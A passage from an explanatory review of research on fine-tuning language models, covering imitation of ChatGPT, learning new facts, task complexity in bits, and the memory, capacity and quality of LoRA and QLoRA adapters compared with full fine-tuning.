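In 2023 many developers tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers to try to reproduce its abilities. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of such answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On tests of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming, however, the tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Starting from a larger base model improved results on these tests, but adding more ChatGPT answers didn't.

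For example, when asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did. Its answer was entirely wrong, but a reader who didn't know the subject could easily have missed that.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. Tuning on these alone raised accuracy on the test considerably, to near ChatGPT's level. Six thousand answers are unlikely to contain most of the facts in the test, so the examples probably improved access to facts the model already had. The study's results also cast doubt on Ji and colleagues' conclusion that more instruction data reduces factual errors. Ji and colleagues inferred this from rising scores on open questions, but ChatGPT assigned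 those scores, and tuning on about 100,000 general ChatGPT answers brought no improvement on Natural Questions.

### New facts

To study fine-tuning examples that contain facts a model lacks, Gekhman and colleagues first tested which questions PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could already answer. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, and for each set they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

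The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown. As it learned the rest, it got more of the test questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the pattern with

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{D} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{D}$$

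where accuracy is in per cent, D is the number of training examples, and the two N's are the numbers of known and unknown facts the model has learned from them. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half costs about four points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best epoch to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

A training set made up entirely of unknown facts did far more damage. On test questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, the tuned model scored 95.6% at its best epoch but only 55.8% after 50 epochs. The errors also spread to types of question not in the training set, so teaching a model where places are can make it wrong about who founded a company. One possible explanation, from research summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), is that newly learned answers become more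 probable even in unrelated contexts.

Raghavendra and colleagues taught a model a hundred news events by fine-tuning, but tested it only on those events. Gekhman's team measured how fine-tuning on new facts affected a model's answers to other questions.

These results support the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that facts come mainly from pretraining, but count against its claim that tuning teaches only style. Training on facts the model sometimes got right led to 43.6% accuracy, while training on facts it always got right led to 40.5%. The two sets had the same size and format, so the difference must come from which facts they contained. Training on facts the model recalled unreliably apparently helped it use others like them.

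Changing the training answer for unknown facts to "I don't know" avoided most of the harm. When half the facts in the training set were unknown to the model, it answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, but its wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, a tradeoff that a hospital might well prefer.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. Ye, Yang and colleagues tested five LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, 2025). Accuracy on factual questions peaked at 240 training examples, or 30 updates, whether or not the facts in them were new to the model.

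Adding examples did more harm when the model did not already know the facts in them. When LLaMA-3 8B trained on facts it could recall in a quarter to a half of attempts, accuracy fell from about 59% with 240 examples to 57.5% with 1,920. When it trained on unknown facts, the same increase in examples lowered accuracy from about 54% to 45.5%. Ye and colleagues' headline result, that 1,920 examples can be up to 14% worse than 240, overstates the effect of size alone because it compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones. Accuracy fell within a single epoch, which suggests that stopping early will not always prevent the damage.

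### Measuring how much a task adds

Counting examples is a crude way to compare these kinds of learning, because one example may contain a great deal that is new to the model and another almost nothing. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure information in bits instead. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can also use a model's weights, meaning its parameters, the definition becomes

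$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P,\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

where T is the task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program.

Suppose a program must score 70% on GSM8K. Without a language model, it would need to contain English grammar, arithmetic and a lot of everyday knowledge, so it would presumably be very long. If it can use a pretrained model, it only has to supply what the model lacks, and the model's weights don't count towards its length. If a short program is enough, most of the information needed for the task was already in the model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that pretraining makes short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

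No general procedure can find the shortest program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore built working programs and measured those, in three ways.

The program can contain training data and code that fine-tunes the model on it. The model compresses the data, using −log₂ p bits for a token to which it gives probability p, so predictable text takes very little space. The four French words in the opening example of supervised fine-tuning, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, would take about 3.4 bits. The program can instead store a finished adapter, normally at 16 bits per trained parameter. A third option is to store a compressed prompt, with worked examples and sometimes an explanation of the task, and leave the weights unchanged. In all three cases, the Python script counts towards the length, but the software libraries it calls do not.

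The best short programs generally used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training data, and the best long ones used adapters. On GSM8K, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of Olmo3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to 72.2%. The script takes up at least 2,832 of those bits, which leaves less than 200 bytes for information about the task. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's English–French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The models were best at following checkable instructions with much longer programs, of a little over 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes.

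Stating a target score settles part of the dispute over whether a thousand examples are enough. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long as the program that scored six points lower. Zhou and colleagues asked what it takes to get a good result, while Raghavendra and colleagues asked when results stop improving. Very little information can be enough for a good result but far too little to reach the point where improvement stops. Program length doesn't determine which target is worth pursuing, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set how short a program or how high a score their hypothesis requires.

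The same measure helps to explain why new facts take many examples to teach. A rule about format is short and applies to every future answer, but a thousand unrelated product codes must each be added to the program separately. The model can't compress them much because it can't predict them.

A short program can still require many labels, because the measured length covers only the finished program, not the data used to find it. The team trained its adapters on full datasets, including 395,000 examples for mathematics. The lengths are also upper bounds, since someone may find shorter programs. The main results cover three tasks and three models, and nobody has measured how long the programs would be without a model.

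### Starting from an instruction-tuned model

A base model has to learn from the training examples that it should answer questions, as well as how to do the task. An instruction-tuned model already answers questions and follows many stated formats, so it can learn more about the task from the same examples.

The program lengths fit this explanation. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. After the model had gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely changed the score. However, this later training included GSM8K training data, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

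Dong and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that training examples for one ability can improve another. LLaMA 33B scored 29.2% in mathematics after training on 430 mathematical examples. When they added 336 conversations and 78 programming exercises, it scored 36.5%. The extra examples contained little school mathematics, so they probably taught something useful for many tasks, such as how to respond to a request. Mixing the full collections lowered the mathematics score slightly, from 57.9% to 56.7%.

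Sakai and colleagues tested base models and their instruction-tuned versions before and after training on each task. The first two rows below are for an English common-sense test and the last two are for its Japanese counterpart.

| Model | Base, before | Instruction-tuned, before | Base, after | Instruction-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 21.6% | 34.8% | 77.0% | 75.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 25.1% | 38.7% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
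| StableLM-ja 7B | 20.5% | 20.5% | 92.8% | 92.9% |
| LLM-jp 13B | 21.7% | 78.3% | 84.8% | 88.5% |

Instruction tuning gave Llama-2 an initial advantage of about 13 points, which disappeared after training on the full set of nearly 10,000 questions. The choice of starting model therefore matters most to a team with few labels. Instruction tuning made no difference for StableLM-ja on this test, so the benefit depends on what the earlier tuning contained. The test prompts included no worked examples, which probably put the base models at a disadvantage.

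LLM-jp's large head start is more simply explained by its instruction-tuning data, which included tasks from the same Japanese collection. The tuned version also scored 43.5% on the English test, against 20.8% for its base model, although it had not trained on the English questions. An instruction-tuned model that learns a public task from a handful of examples may have learned the task before, even if the test questions are new, so a team would get a better test from its firm's own unpublished documents.

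## How low-rank adaptation makes large models trainable on modest hardware

Hardware limits which models a team can fine-tune. A graphics card that runs a 7-billion-parameter model with memory to spare usually cannot train all of the model's parameters, because training takes about eight times as much memory per parameter as running the model.

### What fills the memory

Mixed-precision training with the Adam optimizer, the usual set-up, takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Calculations use a 2-byte copy of the parameter and produce a 2-byte gradient, which gives the direction in which to change it. A second copy of the parameter takes 4 bytes, because a 2-byte number is too coarse to record very small updates. Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates, adds two 4-byte running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*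 (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) cites the same total, 16 gigabytes per billion parameters, as a widely used rule of thumb. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore needs 112 gigabytes, or two 80-gigabyte data-centre cards, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, or 14 cards.

Some full fine-tuning set-ups need less memory. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 780 gigabytes for LLaMA 65B, or 12 bytes per parameter, and the *Panza* figure of just over 60 gigabytes for Mistral-7B works out to between 8 and 9 bytes per parameter. Both presumably leave out the 4-byte copy of the weights or store the optimizer's running averages less precisely. Even so, fully fine-tuning either model takes far more memory than a 24-gigabyte consumer card has.

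LoRA freezes the model, so the computer needs gradients, 4-byte copies and running averages only for the adapter. The frozen weights still take 2 bytes each and now account for nearly all the memory used. *LoRA*, the 2021 paper that introduced the method, reports that on GPT-3 it cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but memory only by a factor of three, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Memory fell less because GPT-3's 175 billion weights alone occupy 350 gigabytes at 2 bytes each.

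Saving more memory requires shrinking the frozen weights. QLoRA stores each one in 4 bits, or half a byte. The totals below are calculated for a typical adapter, with about 40 million parameters for the smaller model and 200 million for the larger.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, 16 bytes per parameter | 112 GB | 1,120 GB |
| LoRA, frozen weights in 16 bits | about 15 GB | about 143 GB |
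| QLoRA, frozen weights in 4 bits | about 4 GB | about 39 GB |

These figures leave out activations, the intermediate results kept to calculate gradients, so measured totals are higher. Activations take up more memory as text length and batch size increase. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of tuning models for finance, reports about 31 gigabytes for Llama-3 8B with 16-bit weights and 8 gigabytes with 4-bit weights. Llama-3 70B took 43 gigabytes with 4-bit weights, which fits on a single 48-gigabyte card.

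Making the adapter smaller saves little memory. When Dettmers and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, the 4-bit weights took up 5,048 megabytes and the adapter's parameters only 26. The gradients stored for a single sequence took up 567 megabytes, but gradient checkpointing, which recalculates intermediate results instead of storing them, reduced that to 18. A user short of memory would therefore do better to turn on checkpointing and use a smaller batch before shrinking the adapter.

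### Four-bit weights

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the computer has to round each weight. It splits the weights into blocks of 64 and records the largest absolute value in each block as a scale. Suppose a simple scheme uses whole numbers from −7 to 7, and the largest absolute value in a block is 0.070. Each step is then 0.010, so a weight of 0.023 becomes 2.3. The computer stores 2 and later restores the weight as 0.020.

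Pretrained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so QLoRA places its quantization levels closer together near zero, which makes each level represent about the same number of weights. It also stores a scale factor for each block of weights. At 32 bits each, these factors would add half a bit per weight. Storing them in 8 bits reduces this to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 gigabytes for a 65-billion-parameter model. QLoRA converts each weight back to 16 bits just before using it, and trains the adapter in 16 bits throughout.

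The rounding seems to do little harm. Dettmers and colleagues tuned LLaMA models of four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, on two instruction sets and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The average score was 53.0% with LoRA on 16-bit weights and 53.1% with QLoRA. Tuning hardly changed the largest model's score, so the smallest model is better evidence of how rounding affects learning. Tuning on FLAN v2 raised the smallest model's score from 35.1% to 45.6% with 16-bit weights and to 44.5% with 4-bit weights.

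Whether QLoRA matches full fine-tuning is less certain. Most of the QLoRA paper's direct comparisons use models with at most 3 billion parameters, because the researchers found larger ones too expensive to tune in full. The exception is a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on the Alpaca data, where adapters matched full fine-tuning only when they covered every layer's weight matrices.

### Why computing power matters less

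A small training set needs little computation, even for a large model. At six operations per parameter per token, LIMA's run took

$$6 \times (65\times10^{9}) \times 750{,}000 \times 15 \approx 4.4\times10^{18}$$

operations, where 65 billion is the number of parameters, 750,000 the number of tokens and 15 the number of epochs. Pretraining the same model on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 120,000 times as many.

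The s1 run needed about 4.6 × 10^18 operations, nearly the same as LIMA's, and took about seven processor-hours. A single processor could therefore do the work within a day if its memory could hold the model and everything that training adds, so full fine-tuning on a thousand examples requires a cluster mainly for its memory. Larger datasets take much longer, and Li and colleagues mention hundreds of processor-hours for moderately sized ones.

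### How the adapter works

Most of a language model's parameters sit in large weight matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. LoRA replaces a chosen matrix W with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The d_out × d_in matrix W stays frozen. Training changes only B, which is d_out × r, and A, which is r × d_in, where r is the rank. The constant α scales the update. At rank 1, A is a single row and B a single column. Multiplying A by the input gives one number, which measures how strongly the input points in the direction of A, and B turns that number into a change in the output. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 such row-column pairs for every matrix it modifies.

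A rank-r adapter adds r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters per matrix, where d_in and d_out are the matrix's input and output dimensions. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million weights, and a rank-16 adapter for it has 131,072 parameters, or 0.8% as many.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so their product is zero and the model's first outputs are exactly those of the original model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. BA is a sum of r terms, so dividing it by r gives an average, which keeps the first update about the same size at any rank.

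After training, the user can add the scaled product to W once, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Alternatively, a server can hold one copy of the model and a small adapter for each customer or task.

The user also chooses which matrices to adapt. Each layer of a Llama model has four attention matrices, which carry information between tokens, and three feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the parameters. The original LoRA work adapted only two of the attention matrices, and many users did the same. Including the feed-forward matrices has consistently given better results in later experiments.

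### Matching full fine-tuning

*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) examines when LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab offers a LoRA training service, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but other groups have reproduced parts of the work. Its researchers tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on a general instruction dataset and on a set of reasoning traces, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. For each rank and for full fine-tuning, they tried a range of learning rates, which set the size of each update, and compared the best results.

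High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss throughout training. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first, but the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. After that, their loss still fell, but each further example reduced it less. For small and medium datasets, Thinking Machines found that using LoRA did not reduce quality, provided the adapters covered the feed-forward matrices.

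That condition matters even on small datasets. On Llama-3.1 8B, adapters on the attention matrices alone did worse at rank 256 than adapters on the feed-forward matrices alone at rank 128, although both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones did not improve results further.

LoRA also needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. The best rate was about ten times as high, and a fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models gave a factor of 9.8. For runs of fewer than about 100 updates the factor seemed nearer 15, though Thinking Machines calls this evidence anecdotal. Runs on small datasets fall in that range, since 1,000 examples in batches of 32 give 31 updates per epoch. Someone who switches to LoRA and keeps the old learning rate may wrongly conclude that the method doesn't work, which the company's *LoRA Primer* describes as a common mistake.

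*Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) shows that the factor of ten depends on the starting values of A and B. When the update was not divided by the rank, starting with zeros in A and random numbers in B made the best learning rate the same as for full fine-tuning. With the usual starting values and the same scaling, the paper's theory implies that the best learning rate halves whenever the rank quadruples. The theory treats a single adapted layer and a simplified optimizer, but sweeps on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model agreed with it.

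LoRA can also fall behind full fine-tuning when batches are large. In Thinking Machines' tests on 10,000 reasoning examples, increasing the batch size hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help. The gap was small with batches of 32, and both methods did best with small batches, so this limit should rarely matter for small datasets.

LoRA also saves about a third of the computation. Full fine-tuning passes each token forward through a weight matrix, passes the error back, and calculates a gradient for every weight. These three steps take about the same amount of computation, and LoRA replaces the third with a much smaller calculation for A and B. For a matrix 4,096 wide, the total comes to 67% of full fine-tuning at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256. Less computation does not guarantee faster training. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets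 Less*, timed standard software and found that LoRA tended to train more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

The replications cover smaller models and different tasks. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* trained Qwen3-4B on 6,400 examples and found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning, again with a best learning rate about ten times higher. Hugging Face's guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, reports matching results at rank 1 for a 3-billion-parameter model, though with reinforcement learning instead of labelled responses. Baseten (2025), a company that runs models for customers, tested LoRA on writing up clinical notes. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning at every dataset size up to 30,000 examples, while ranks 1 and 4 began to do worse at 30,000.

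### How much an adapter can hold

According to Thinking Machines, low-rank adapters fall behind when the training data contains more information than they have the capacity to store. They estimate the information in a dataset from the model's loss on text it has not yet trained on, which is typically about 0.69 nats, or one bit, per token. LIMA's 750,000 tokens therefore contain about 750,000 bits that the model could not already predict. Earlier work on synthetic facts found that networks can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter on all the matrices of Llama-3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters, so it could hold up to 6 million bits, eight times what LIMA contains.

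Thinking Machines cautions that the one bit per token in this estimate is what a model would need to memorise the training text perfectly, and that learning to generalise should take less. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from very long training on synthetic data, so it is an upper limit on storage and does not show how fast an adapter learns. The company considers it an open question how much capacity supervised learning needs, and does not claim to predict exactly when LoRA will fall behind.

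As a very rough guide for everyday use, it recommends at least one adapter parameter for every response token. On an 8-billion-parameter model, LIMA would need rank 1, and the largest set that O'Neill and colleagues used, with 15.1 million response tokens, would need about rank 6. By this rule, the default rank of 32 in the company's service is more than enough for almost any dataset of a few thousand examples.

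Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured capacity directly. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can only predict them by storing them. Each sequence contains 704 bits, and if the tuned model can compress it to 200, the adapter must have stored the other 504. The table gives results for a very small model of 2.2 million parameters after 256,000 updates.

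| What the researchers trained | Trained parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on feed-forward matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| Prompt tuning | 36,000 | 0.19 |

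The results support the estimate of 2 bits per parameter. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and the figure was still rising when training stopped. The results also support adapting the feed-forward matrices. Adapters on these matrices stored 1.5 times as much per parameter as attention adapters of the same size on the small model, and over four times as much on the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Tan and colleagues tested no model with more than 1.5 billion parameters. If 2 bits per parameter also holds for larger models, a rank-16 adapter on a 7-billion-parameter model could store about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

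Ordinary fine-tuning may use only a tiny part of this capacity. When the same researchers trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 three-digit additions, accuracy on new sums rose from 77% to around 95%, but the adapter stored only about 193 bits specific to the training examples. Private details are different because nothing else in the training set helps to predict them. When random two-digit codes each appeared in four training examples, and so 12 times over three epochs, the adapter stored 5.4 of each code's 6.6 bits. A hospital that shares an adapter trained on patient records could therefore be sharing parts of those records.

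### Where LoRA has fallen short

The main evidence against LoRA comes from Biderman and colleagues, who tuned Llama-2 7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject, one dataset was a set of question-and-answer pairs, about 110,000 for code and 395,000 for mathematics. The other was up to 20 billion tokens of raw text for continued pretraining. They searched for the best learning rate for each method. The table gives the peak scores on HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics.

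| Training data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Code, question-and-answer pairs | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, question-and-answer pairs | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Code, raw text | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 20.3% | 29.3% |

These four rows are consistent with the capacity argument. A rank-256 adapter on this model has about 640 million parameters and could hold roughly 1.3 billion bits. The question-and-answer sets contain 73 and 103 million tokens, well within that limit, while the raw text far exceeds it.

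Lower ranks fit the argument less well. After four epochs on the code pairs, rank 16 scored 35.8% and rank 64 scored 41.7%, eight points behind full fine-tuning. Yet the rank-64 adapter satisfied the working rule, since its roughly 160 million parameters were more than twice the number of tokens in the set. On mathematics, rank 64 reached 62.4%, close to full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that mathematics in English is closer to the model's pretraining data and so requires a smaller change.

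Part of the disagreement may come from what each group measured. Thinking Machines compared loss, while Biderman's team counted working programs, a count that can differ noticeably between models with similar loss. Another possible reason is that adapters do not use all their rank. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that the updates LoRA learns are concentrated in far fewer directions than the rank allows, especially at high ranks. Multiplying the number of parameters by 2 bits would then overestimate an adapter's capacity.

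Full fine-tuning also changed the weights in ways that a low-rank adapter could not closely reproduce. Biderman and colleagues compared the weights before and after continued pretraining on code, and needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter to account for 90% of the difference. They caution that a low-rank change might work just as well, since nothing in full fine-tuning favours finding one. They did not repeat the analysis for question-and-answer data.

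The scale α complicates comparisons between ranks. Biderman and colleagues found that high ranks helped only when α was set to twice the rank, and that raising the learning rate instead was a poor substitute. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that raising the learning rate worked nearly as well. A high-rank adapter scored 76.6% on GSM8K with α at 256, and 76.1% with α at 16 and a learning rate five times higher. Plain LoRA with well-chosen settings also beat every modified version in that comparison. Some published weaknesses of LoRA may therefore result from the settings used.

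In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (October 2026) trained models to label prompts as safe or unsafe, using about 29,000 examples and up to 15 runs per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning outperformed rank-16 LoRA by 2 to 3 percentage points. The adapter's capacity cannot explain this gap, because it had 8 million parameters and the labels contained at most about 29,000 bits of information, one per example.

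The learning rate could explain the gap between the two methods. When Alderete and colleagues repeated the comparison on one of their two models, searching for the best rate in the same way for both methods, the gap closed. They did not run this search on the other model, which generates text as a chatbot does. Both models have only 400 million parameters, so the study is weak evidence either way about models of 7 billion or more. Changing the training responses made a larger difference than changing the method. LoRA gained 4.0 points when the model learned to write a one-sentence reason after its verdict, and nothing when the researchers replaced the reason with an uninformative sentence of the same length.

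Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, returned to Llama-2, at 7 billion parameters, and the mathematics pairs that Biderman's team had used. After trying a range of learning rates, they found that full fine-tuning with Adam learned at least as much as LoRA and forgot less. A team with enough memory for full fine-tuning therefore has no clear reason to prefer LoRA for quality. However, this training set had hundreds of thousands of examples, so the result may not hold for a thousand.

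### Adapters of a few parameters

Ordinary LoRA can go no lower than rank 1, which still means training about 3 million parameters on an 8-billion-parameter model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) present TinyLoRA, an adapter that can train far fewer. It starts from the main directions in which each frozen matrix already acts and trains a few numbers that adjust how the matrix combines them. Many matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one trained parameter.

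They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the GSM8K problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions. The untuned model scored 76%.

| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference from reinforcement learning to how much information each method requires the model to absorb. A written solution contains many tokens, and supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them, including wording irrelevant to getting the answer right. A reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, indicating only whether the answer was right. Tan and colleagues' addition experiment is consistent with this explanation, since reinforcement learning matched the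 accuracy of supervised fine-tuning while storing about a third as much information about the particular examples.

Thirteen parameters are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so it must have had the ability already. Some of the gain may have come from putting answers in the right form rather than from better mathematics, because the untuned model's GSM8K score was 76% in these tests but 88.2% in another set in the same paper. In that second set, training 13 parameters raised the score to 91.8%. The gains were larger on harder tests. Training 196 parameters raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 53.2%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%. Llama models needed more parameters than Qwen models for the same result, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics.

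These results give no reason to use an adapter smaller than rank 1 when someone has labelled responses but no automatic way to check new answers. Smaller adapters save almost no memory and learn less from written examples.

### Memory and the number of examples

LoRA and QLoRA reduce the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, but they do not reduce the number of examples needed. Discussions of small datasets often assume that a thousand examples can suffice only because LoRA trains so few parameters, although Zhou and colleagues trained all 65 billion parameters of LIMA on that many. If a dataset fails to teach a task under full fine-tuning, freezing the model's original weights is unlikely to help.

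*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) comes close to a direct test. The researchers tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for five epochs on the 1,000 s1 questions, paired with reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. They did this once updating all the weights and once training only a rank-1 adapter, which had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model.

| Test | Untuned | Rank-1 LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
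|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate science | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapter recovered between 73% and 90% of the improvement. The remaining gaps are three questions on AIME, six on MATH500 and two on GPQA, so they may be partly due to chance. Training several thousand times as many parameters on the same examples made little difference to the scores.

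Changing the training examples while keeping the method fixed made a large difference to chat performance. Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to tune LLaMA 65B on several instruction sets and had GPT-4 grade the answers to 80 chat prompts against ChatGPT's. The model tuned on about 9,000 conversations written by volunteers achieved 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. The model tuned on 450,000 examples sampled from FLAN v2, most of them academic language tasks, achieved 48.4%. However, the FLAN v2 model did slightly better on MMLU, scoring 63.9% compared with 62.2% for the model tuned on conversations.

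## Overfitting, repeated passes and forgetting with few examples

Having far more parameters than examples is less reason to worry about overfitting in fine-tuning than in training from random parameters, because fine-tuning starts from parameters that already predict text well.

### Why the parameter count misleads

Countless settings of a large model's parameters would reproduce a thousand training responses, and most of them would produce nonsense on any other prompt. But fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters and changes them in small steps, so it tends to stop at a solution close to them. Whatever the examples do not train the model to change stays roughly as it was after pretraining.

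Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much freedom the training needs. They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

where θ₀ is the full list of pretrained parameters, z is a short list of d trainable numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those few numbers over all the parameters. Training starts with z at zero, which is the original model. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d at which the tuned model reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

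RoBERTa-Large, a model with 355 million parameters, needed only 207 trained numbers, its intrinsic dimension on the task, to judge whether two sentences are paraphrases. The training set had about 3,700 examples, so the model had about 96,000 parameters per example, but there were about 18 examples for every number trained. The researchers also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa model from scratch and measured its intrinsic dimension every 10,000 updates. It fell on all six test tasks as pretraining went on, although the model had not seen any of the task data. Across existing models, larger ones generally had a lower intrinsic dimension, the opposite of what we would expect if having more parameters made overfitting worse.

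RoBERTa-Large is about a twentieth of the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the tasks only required choosing a label. The 90% threshold is also generous. If full fine-tuning gives 85% accuracy, 76.5% counts as success, even though the model makes over 50% more errors. Writing out full solutions requires training more parameters. In the TinyLoRA experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million trained parameters.

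A low intrinsic dimension does not guarantee good results on new cases either. By a textbook bound, if someone can describe the change to the model in b bits and trains on n examples, then with 95% probability the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate on the training set by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

At 16 bits each, 207 numbers take 3,312 bits. With 3,700 examples, the bound is 56 percentage points, which is useless for a yes-or-no task, and with 1,000 examples it exceeds 100. The bound becomes informative only for large datasets. It is 11 points on a similar task with 363,000 examples, where RoBERTa-Large needed 774 numbers. The intrinsic-dimension results therefore explain why fine-tuning on a thousand examples can work, but checking whether it did requires a test on held-out cases.

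### Two studies of repeated passes

A team with a thousand labelled examples has to decide how many times to train on them. LIMA used up to 15 epochs, and two studies from 2026 seem to give opposite advice on whether that is too many.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues tuned base models on long worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and other subjects. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, so a run could pass once over 51,200 examples or 128 times over 400. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA.

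| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Training tokens Olmo3-7B predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 84.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 100% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 100% |

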